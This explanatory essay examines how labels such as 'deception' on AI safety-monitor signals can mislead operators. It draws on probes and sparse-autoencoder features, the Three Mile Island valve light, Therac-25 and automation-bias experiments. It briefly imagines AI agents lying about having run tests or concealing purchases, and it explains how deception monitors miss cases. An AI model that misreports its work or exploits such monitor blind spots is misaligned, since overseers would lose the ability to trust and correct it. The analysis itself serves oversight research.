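# When readable labels on safety monitor signals mislead human operators

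## What a label on a monitor signal claims and how it can be wrong

A safety monitor tracks another system and reports signals about its safety. Examples include instrument panels in power stations and programs that score a language model's conversations for signs of trouble. A signal is one number or light on the monitor's display, and its label is a few words, such as "toxicity", "deception" or "valve closed", that state what it measures. The operator reads the signals and decides whether to act on them, often with little other information. The operator may therefore trust or overrule the machine because of a label that nobody has checked.

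Suppose an operator reviews transcripts of an AI agent's work. Beside each transcript, the screen shows a bar labeled "deception" that turns red when its value passes 0.5. For one transcript the bar reads 0.03, so the operator approves the work.

To produce the value shown on the bar, the monitor took a few thousand numbers from inside the model, multiplied each by a weight, added them up and mapped the total to the range from 0 to 1. Somebody, perhaps a researcher or another language model, separately attached the word "deception", which nothing in the calculation refers to. The operator then made a separate decision to approve, and could have read the transcript closely whatever the bar showed.

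Any one of these can go wrong while the others are fine. For example, a signal may be computed correctly but have a false label, or the label may be accurate but the operator may ignore it. Research therefore provides two kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. A test of a label compares the signal with what happened in the transcripts and needs no operator. A test of operators shows people signals and records what they do, often using labels or advice that the experimenters made up. Even if such an experiment found that people follow a false label nine times in ten, it would not show that any label on the market is false.

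### Where signals come from

Many signals are outputs of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. One classifier can give several scores at once. For example, a comment filter may rate the same sentence for toxicity, threats and insults. Each of these outputs is a classifier dimension. Its label normally comes from the question that human annotators answered when they marked up the training data.

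Other signals come from inside a neural network. As the network processes an input, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect one property. To build a deception probe, they collect honest and deceptive transcripts and train the probe to tell them apart, so they choose the label before they have the signal.

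The labels for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are written only after training. An SAE is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a feature that responds to some pattern in the text, and the strength of that response is the feature's activation. Training produces thousands of unnamed features. A language model usually then labels each one after reading texts on which the feature responded strongly.

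Probes and features are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as explaining what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. The paper sets the goal of a running log of an AI system's most relevant propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be true. This is much more ambitious than a bar on a screen. Each entry would label some internal quantity, so a safety team could use the log only as far as the labels were right.

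A label is validated when someone has tested it against independent evidence of what the signal responds to. The evidence is not independent if the annotators saw the score before they judged the transcripts, or if the test texts came from the same set that suggested the label. In either case, agreement between the signal and the label proves little.

### Four ways a label can fail

The signal's recall is the share of deceptive transcripts on which it fires. Its precision is the share of transcripts it fires on that are deceptive.

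A signal with low recall misses most cases of what its label names. For example, a signal built from examples of agents lying about having run their tests may not respond at all when an agent conceals a purchase. Operators have difficulty noticing this failure because a missed case raises no alarm. Every alarm they do open may be genuine, and each one leads them to trust the signal more than they should.

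The opposite problem is low precision, where the bar goes red for harmless text such as a short story about a swindler, a role-play, or a summary of a fraud trial. Operators notice this fairly soon because they spend a few minutes on each false alarm. They may then ask for a better monitor, or they may stop opening red transcripts.

A label can also fit many signals at once. A large dictionary might hold dozens of features whose labels mention deception, where one responds to the word "lie", another to con artists in novels and another to talk of keeping secrets. If the operator's screen displays only one of them, that feature can stay inactive while another responds strongly. Nobody can discover this problem by studying the displayed feature alone, because it arises from the other features in the dictionary that fit the same label.

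Lastly, the signal may track something that merely accompanies deception. For example, the deceptive agents in the training set may have apologised often, and the signal may respond to apologies. Recall and precision are both high as long as deception and apologies go together, but they fall when deceptive agents don't apologise or honest ones do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls this shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations in its training data that let it produce correct answers for the wrong reasons.

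These failures overlap in practice, since a signal that tracks apologies instead of deception will eventually show poor recall or poor precision. But they need different fixes. More varied examples may raise a probe's recall, and a higher threshold usually improves precision but causes more misses. Neither helps much with a signal that tracks apologies, which can be identified by testing it on transcripts that contain only one of the two, apology or deception.

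### What a wrong guess about recall does to the operator's beliefs

A bad label can lead an operator to overestimate how much deception a signal catches. Suppose deception occurs in 5% of transcripts and the signal has a 5% false alarm rate, meaning that it fires on 5% of honest transcripts. The operator knows both figures, but nobody has measured the signal's recall. Because the signal is labeled "deception", the operator assumes that it catches 90% of deceptive transcripts, when it actually catches 20%.

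Write *p* for the share of transcripts that are deceptive, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the risk that a transcript is deceptive:

after silence: *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

after an alarm: *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Out of 10,000 transcripts, 500 are deceptive and 9,500 are honest, and the formulas reduce to counting.

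| | Operator's belief (recall 90%) | Truth (recall 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, signal fires | 450 | 100 |
| Deceptive, signal silent | 50 | 400 |
| Honest, signal fires | 475 | 475 |
| Honest, signal silent | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Risk after silence | 50 / 9,075, about 0.6% | 400 / 9,425, about 4.2% |
| Risk after an alarm | 450 / 925, about 49% | 100 / 575, about 17% |

The operator misjudges the risk after both silence and an alarm, and the error after silence is worse. Before the operator checks the signal, a transcript has a 5% chance of being deceptive. A silent signal lowers that only to 4.2%, but the operator believes it has fallen to 0.6% and could reasonably decide to stop reading silent transcripts, which include 400 of the 500 deceptive ones. After an alarm, the operator expects roughly even odds of deception but finds honest work about five times in six. This error wastes time,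 but the operator still reads the transcript.

The number of alarms reveals the mistake only to an operator who already knows how common deception is, and measuring that is one of the reasons for having a monitor. That operator would expect 925 alarms at 90% recall and see only 575. An operator who doesn't know this, but still believes the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, would see alarms on 5.75% of transcripts, conclude that just 0.9% are deceptive, and mistake the low alarm count for good news about the model.

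These figures are invented, though researchers have since tested real features with deception labels on models that lie. The example also assumes that the operator reasons perfectly from the numbers, which people generally do not. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses breast cancer screening to illustrate base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram has 80% sensitivity (the medical word for recall) and 90% specificity (a 10% false alarm rate), only about 7% of those who test positive once have cancer. Physicians asked for that figure sometimes give the sensitivity instead.

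An operator who made the same mistake would read a red bar as a 90% chance of deception when the true chance is 17%. The effects of a false label and a common reasoning error can therefore add up. Von Felten and colleagues studied a related combination in an online experiment with 46 people. Participants sorted fictitious patients into colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of an AI tool, one version of which was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. That version made people worse at matching their reliance to the tool's performance, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study is small, its participants were lay people, and it tested skewed advice rather than false labels. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that users will correct for a flawed signal just by working with it.

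### McDermott's wishful mnemonics

People have complained about names of this sort for nearly as long as the programs have existed. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in the *SIGART Newsletter*, a bulletin for AI researchers. According to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, McDermott focused on three mistakes, one of which was "wishful mnemonics." Programmers use "mnemonic" to mean an easily remembered name for a piece of code. A mnemonic is wishful when it describes an ability that the programmer only hopes the code has.

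McDermott's main example, which Mitchell quotes, is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The name assumes what the researcher ought to demonstrate, and it may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, retells another case from the paper. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames the second node G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but its contents no longer look much like knowledge.

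If the operator's screen showed "G0034: 0.03" instead of "deception: 0.03", the number and the evidence behind it would be the same. Any confidence the operator lost because of the change would have come from the word "deception".

Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers tend to name these tests after the skill they hope to measure, as with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset or the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs beat the human scores on such tests, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell objects that the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and that programs could pass many of them by using shortcuts. The objection still applies even though models have improved enormously since 2021, because a higher score does not show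 that a test measures the skill it is named after.

Mitchell argues that these words can do harm even though the people who build the systems know they are shorthand. The public and the press do not know this, and the shorthand can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. Operators fall somewhere between these groups. They have more training than a newspaper reader, but they did not build the monitor and may never have met anyone who did.

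McDermott's remedy of replacing a suggestive name with a meaningless one like G0034 works less well for monitor signals. A programmer can still read the code without the name, but an operator with two hundred transcripts to clear cannot tell from G0034 whether to call the security team, a lawyer or nobody. Monitor signals need labels in words, so the remaining option is to test those labels, which takes longer than choosing them and needs funding.

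### Measuring what operators do

An override is an operator's decision to go against what the machine recommends or reports. On the deception screen, an operator can override the signal by clearing a red transcript or by flagging one that raised no alert, since the absence of an alert is also a report. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say that people should ideally follow an AI recommendation if and only if it is correct, and override it otherwise. They add that people in experiments often fail to do this because they cannot tell good advice from bad.

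Overreliance means following a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cue instead of searching for evidence oneself, is one of several causes of overreliance. An operator can also read and weigh the whole transcript and still over-rely by deferring to a mistaken signal.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. A questionnaire about how far operators trust a signal therefore does not show what they will do when the signal is wrong.

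Counting how often people agree with the AI is also not enough, because they might have given the same answer without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and ask again. They exclude cases where the first answer already matched the advice, and compute two ratios from the rest.

**RAIR** (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to its answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

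**RSR** (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their own answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Someone who always follows the machine's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR.

Suppose an operator judges 100 transcripts as deceptive or honest before seeing the monitor's verdict. The operator is wrong and the monitor right on 30, and the operator switches to the monitor's answer on 12 of those, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 12/30, or 0.40. The operator is right and the monitor wrong on another 20, and the operator keeps the original answer on 15 of those, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 15/20, or 0.75. The two agree on the remaining 50, of which 40 are correct, and the operator keeps those answers.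 The operator ends with 12 + 15 + 40 = 67 correct answers, compared with 60 for the operator alone and 70 for the monitor alone.

Suppose the monitor gets a more impressive label and nothing else changes. The operator now switches in 27 of the 30 cases and holds firm in only 4 of the 20, so RAIR rises to 0.90, RSR drops to 0.20, and the total comes to 71. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when person and AI together beat either one alone, and by that standard the new label is an improvement. Yet the operator now gives up 16 right answers instead of 5. If most of those 16 are deceptive transcripts that the operator had caught unaided, a safety team would not want the trade. Reporting both ratios makes the trade visible, which a single accuracy figure does not.

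Measured values of RAIR and RSR don't always show people relying too much on a machine. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier, and chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. With plain advice, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, so participants rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. When the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier, RAIR rose to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR changed little, to 69%. Caution was reasonable when half of the advice was wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how people treat a monitor with a good record.

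It is uncertain how far such experiments apply to working operators. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies that measure appropriate reliance by what people do rather than what they report feeling, and found 22 that met their criteria. Novices took part in 20 of them and people with relevant expertise in two. The measures vary between studies, so their figures are hard to compare. Most of the studies also had participants give their own answer first and then decide again, as RAIR and RSR require. Operators usually see the score and the transcript together. Answering first makes people do the search that automation bias can lead them to skip, so the two ratios may well understate the problem in a control room.

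### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to supply systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the article requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but not to reduce it. The requirement also leaves out the organisations that use the systems, although they control workload and training, two causes of the bias. The article does not mention testing the words on a signal; the duty to enable correct interpretation comes closest. These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*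 (European Union, 2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the Act's listed areas of use, such as education and asylum, and at 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product safety law.

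## The valve light at Three Mile Island and the first automation-bias experiments

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while cooling water escaped from the reactor and part of the core melted.

The valve was a pilot-operated relief valve (PORV). The water that cools this type of reactor is far hotter than its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, regulates that pressure. The PORV sits on top of the tank. An electrical signal opens it to release steam when the pressure climbs too high, and the valve should close when the signal stops. If it sticks open, operators can shut a second valve in the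 same line, the block valve.

That morning the pumps supplying the plant's steam generators stopped, the pressure rose, and the PORV opened as designed. It should have closed about ten seconds later. The panel light followed the electrical signal to the valve, so it went dark when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the operators relied on this light and did not heed other indications that the valve was open.

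In the terms used for the deception bar, the light tracked the command to close the valve, which merely accompanies a closed valve. The command and the valve's position match as long as the valve works, so the light could be accurate every day until the valve failed, which was the one time the operators needed it.

### What the other instruments showed

Several readings pointed to an open valve, including the temperature of the pipe that carried steam away from the PORV. According to the narrative in the President's Commission report, an emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The operators saw high readings but attributed them to other causes. The PORV or a neighboring valve had been leaking for some time, so the pipe was usually hot, and the shift supervisor thought the pipe was still cooling after the PORV had opened briefly.

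The escaping coolant also ran into a drain tank, where the pressure rose until a safety disc burst. The gauges for this tank were on the back of the control panel, out of the operators' sight.

Pressure in the reactor was falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators had learned in training to judge how full the whole system was from that level. This works in normal operation but fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, because water moves up toward the leak and steam forming in the overheated core pushes more water after it. The plant had no instrument that measured the water level around the core.

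The rising water level in the pressurizer made the operators fear that the plant was "going solid", meaning that water would fill the pressurizer and leave no steam cushion to control the pressure. The emergency pumps had started automatically and were injecting 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators cut this to less than 100. According to the commission, the system lost some 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The pumps could have replaced this loss at their original rate but not at the reduced one.

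The light was only part of the cause. The President's Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps. It also blamed poor training and a procedure for a stuck PORV that omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

An earlier incident supports the view that the level reading caused much of the harm. In September 1977 a PORV stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. Nothing serious followed, because the plant was running at only 9% power and the operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same event at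 full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), passed the lesson on to other plants.

The valve light at Three Mile Island led the operators to miss the leak, and the level gauge led them to cut off the water that would have made up for it. Both instruments were working, but each measured something close to what the operators wanted to know, and they treated it as the same thing.

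### Showing the valve or showing the command

Engineers concluded from the accident that a display should show the measured state of the equipment or make clear that it shows only a command. The *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for one.

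Following the second half of the rule would have cost almost nothing. A label reading "close signal sent" would have told the operators that they still had to find out whether the valve was closed. But it would not have told them the valve's actual position, and regulators asked for more. NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that the action plan drawn up after the accident called for every operating plant, and every applicant for an operating license, to have relief and safety valve position indication in the control room. Plants could meet this requirement with a sensor on the valve or a reliable way of detecting flow through it.

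EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated a way of detecting flow with microphone-like sensors attached to the outside of the valve or the pipe next to it. Steam rushing through an open valve is far louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. These sensors do not measure the valve's position either, but they respond to escaping steam, which is what the operators most need to know about.

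Direct indicators can fail too. *Checking Remote Position Indicators* (1993), the US Department of Energy's guidance on independent verification, warns that a fault in the sensor, wiring or display can make a position light wrong. It therefore tells staff to check valves on the spot unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. The NRC had taken a more relaxed view in 1985. Its staff searched the incident reports that plants had filed and judged that valve indicators showed the wrong position too rarely to justify relying on local checks alone. Incident reports are an imperfect basis for that judgment because they leave out errors that nobody noticed, but the search was still an attempt to find out how often a class of labels was false.

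Some current control software shows both the state the system has requested for a valve and the valve's actual state. AVEVA's *Valve Status by Color symbol component* (2024), the documentation for one such product, describes a valve symbol with separate colors for the two, so an operator looking at a stuck valve would see that they differ.

The accident also exposed problems with alarms. More than 100 went off in its early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag hanging on the panel had covered an indicator light for one of the emergency feedwater valves.

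NRC's *Task I.D* describes the response, which required plants to review their control room designs and install a console that displays the main safety measurements together. The NRC's current guidance for such reviews is *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, last revised in July 2020. It has a section on labels, and its section on alarms covers which conditions should trigger an alarm, where to set the threshold, how to filter and suppress the rest, and what the message should contain. Another part covers displays and sensors that have partly failed. The guidelines are not legal requirements, and reviewers may accept a design that departs from them.

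These guidelines cover only human factors, meaning how people perceive and use the equipment, and leave instrumentation and control to other reviews. A reviewer could so confirm that operators can read and understand a label without checking what is wired to the light. The label on an AI monitor can similarly be approved without being checked against what the classifier detects if one team designs the screen and another trains the classifier.

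### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 is the standard argument against replacing panel words that can mislead with codes that suggest nothing, as McDermott proposed for programs. This computer-controlled machine treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

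In March 1986, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the one for electrons. The speed of the correction triggered a software fault. The machine fired a beam at the strength used for X-rays without the equipment that normally goes in its path, then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation available called this a "dose input 2" error. The manufacturer later explained that the code meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

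The operator pressed the key for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. In April the same operator saw the same message while treating another patient, who died within weeks.

The operator had little reason to treat the code as an emergency. Malfunction messages were common on the Therac-25, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. The manual did not explain them, and she could resume treatment with a single keystroke. A message such as "dose may be far too high, check the patient" would have given her a reason to stop. The case is good evidence that an unreadable label can be dangerous.

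The accident is weaker evidence that readable words would have been enough. The operator saw so many harmless interruptions that she might have learned to dismiss a clear warning as well. The screen also had a plainly labeled dose reading, and it was false. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so the screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units prescribed when he had received a huge overdose. With a readable version of "Malfunction 54", the operator would have seen a true warning alongside a false reading, and the accident doesn't show which one she would have believed.

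### Experiments with silent and mistaken aids

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people follow a false signal, because investigators study the cases where someone did. Experiments can also count the cases where people caught the error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment in which Mosier and colleagues (1992) put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Only 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

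In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, and errors of commission when they take a wrong action it recommended despite contradictory information.

Their 80 student participants flew a simulated flight that required them to do several things at once, including watching a set of gauges. Some had only the gauges. Others also had an automated aid that signaled when a gauge needed attention and gave instructions for responding. The gauges were always accurate. The aid was very reliable, but the experimenters made it miss some events and give wrong instructions about others.

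When the aid did not flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and the aided students missed events largely because they were waiting for a prompt. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

The omission result is more secure because it has a direct comparison group. Students without an aid received no bad instructions, so nobody can say how many of the wrong actions were ordinary mistakes. Both figures measure how people behave when an aid fails, in a laboratory where nobody could be hurt. The aid improved accuracy when it worked properly, so neither figure means that it made people worse overall. Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study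 by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

These experiments test operators rather than labels. In the deception example, a wrong calculation led the operator to skip transcripts on which the monitor was silent. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiments stopped checking their gauges without making any calculation, even though they knew the aid was imperfect.

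More recent studies test advice from AI systems. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed automation bias to too much trust or too little attention. The review adds other influences, including professional expertise, knowledge of how AI works, and how hard the output is to verify. Explanations often made users more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Getting people to put effort into checking helped more.

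This evidence is limited because Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, where many human-computer interaction researchers publish, and treated automation bias and complacency, or slack monitoring of a machine, as interchangeable. Combining the two is a reasonable way to gather a scattered literature, but their conclusions don't distinguish people who never looked at the contrary evidence from people who looked and followed the machine anyway. The distinction matters because more time or a better-placed gauge may help someone who never looked, but won't help someone who read the gauge and disbelieved it.

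### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, people follow a machine's cue, or the absence of one, without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, which they regard as deference, people have attended to the contrary evidence but still follow the machine, giving its judgment more authority than their own.

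Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

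Their example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), which asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved 29 of those estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong, about 7% of all estimates. Those 38 cases lower the experts' relative self-reliance (RSR), but the 7% is not an RSR figure because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the experts had no wrong advice to resist. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

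A skeptic can reply that the pathologists were being reasonable, since an expert who is unsure of an estimate and knows that the AI is usually good may do well to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk, and the officer follows it because it has usually been right. But the officer also knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes, which is a specific reason to distrust this score.

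The example is convincing, but it depends on the officer knowing about the flaw. If people don't know of a flaw, calling them biased whenever the machine they followed turns out to be wrong is judging by hindsight. A person who sensibly follows a system that is right 95% of the time would count as biased in the other 5%. A real case closer to the loan officer's comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong.

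Labeling advice can be enough to make people defer to it. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people decided whether to cooperate with another player after studying that player's record. Among those who judged the player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

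The operators at Three Mile Island do not fit easily into either category. Their failure to consult the drain tank gauges looks like weak bias, but it may not meet the definition used by Jovchevski and colleagues, who count evidence as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could recognize the contradiction with reasonable effort. They exclude cases where equipment design or workload makes this take too much effort. The gauges were on the back of a panel and the accident involved more than 100 alarms, so the exclusion may well apply.

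The pipe temperature is a different case, because the operators saw the readings and still believed the valve was shut. This counts as strong bias under the 2026 definition, for which even registering contrary evidence is enough. But it was a mild form, because the operators had an innocent explanation for the hot pipe, and the light made that explanation seem sufficient. They did not first conclude that the valve was open and then defer to the light. The temperature reading had been high for weeks, whereas the students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had gauges that were always right.

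The temperature and pressure readings were still enough for a supervisor arriving for the next shift to suspect the PORV and have the block valve closed at 6:22 a.m.

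## Experiments with empty, false and persuasive explanations

Many AI systems now justify a verdict with a sentence or two shown beside it. Researchers can measure the effect of this explanation by giving two groups the same verdict, showing only one group the explanation, and comparing how often each group follows the verdict. They can also use explanations that are false or contain no information. Like the experiments on automation bias, these experiments test operators rather than labels.

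### Reasons that contain no information

In the best-known experiment with an empty reason, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let them go first (*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, 1978). Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier. The experiment involved no automated advice.

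When the favor was small (five pages), 60% of people agreed to the bare request, 94% agreed when they heard the real reason, and 93% agreed when they heard the empty one. When the favor was large (20 pages), the empty reason had no effect, with 24% agreeing whether or not they heard it, while 42% agreed when they heard the real reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the familiar form of a justified request without thinking about its content, unless the favor is large enough to make them consider it.

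For an operator, accepting a monitor's all-clear can be like granting a small favor, even when a mistake would do serious harm. Accepting it takes no effort and saves the operator from reading the transcript, and if the all-clear is wrong, the harm may fall on someone else.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the small-favor version to a phone app. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain each recommendation was.

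Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other groups. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand.

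The tie at four does not show that empty and real explanations work equally well. If real explanations persuaded half of all users and empty ones only 30%, the empty ones would still do as well or better in about one in four studies with ten people per group. The 95% confidence interval around the tie extends roughly 40 percentage points in each direction. Even the gap between none and four could be chance (*p* is about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). Eiband and colleagues did not test their results for significance, and they called for larger studies.

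One of the supposedly empty explanations also had some content. It promised users the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This is a poor reason, but the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The four who chose it in the group with real explanations instead mentioned the app's high certainty, so the two groups may have reached the same total for different reasons.

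Eiband and colleagues recommend that later experiments compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Without the empty explanations, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

### Misleading reasons for a random guess

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested explanations that were misleading rather than empty. Their 162 participants used a system called SAL3 to judge whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. SAL3 guessed at random between two possible answers, and the researchers chose cases on which it was right exactly half the time.

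One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw justifications that the researchers' software built from similar cases in the data. For example, SAL3 rated a 28-year-old woman as low risk, and the justification was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. The percentage was accurate, but it wasn't used to make the prediction, and the explanation omitted the number of people in the comparison.

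Participants answered each question, saw SAL3's prediction, and could then change their answer. In 473 cases, their first answer differed from SAL3's. The odds of switching to SAL3's answer were 2.18 times as high for people who saw explanations. If a third of people would switch without an explanation, about 52% would switch with one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 4.56, which corresponds to a range of 34% to 70% in this example. The experiment is reasonable evidence that misleading explanations have an effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

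The explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and more likely to report trusting the system. People who were sure of their first answer rarely switched (about 14% with an explanation and 10% without), and those with no confidence in it usually did (about 87% and 71%). Sadeghi and colleagues highlight a larger increase among people who were fairly confident, from under 25% without an explanation to over 50% with one. However, the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between confidence levels in their statistical model, so this larger increase may be due to chance.

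The researchers counted switches to right and wrong predictions together, so their result does not give separate figures for relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). But nobody has a good reason to switch more often when the system is guessing.

### False verdicts on news headlines

SAL3's explanations were accurate figures unrelated to its predictions. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) went further and used explanations that argued for false conclusions. The 589 participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false". Others saw the verdict followed by "because" and an explanation from GPT-3, an early large language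 model. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

The table gives the effect of wrong feedback on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False verdict alone | Further effect of a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

False explanations misled people more than false verdicts alone did, but the three-word verdict accounts for about 70% of the total effect in both rows.

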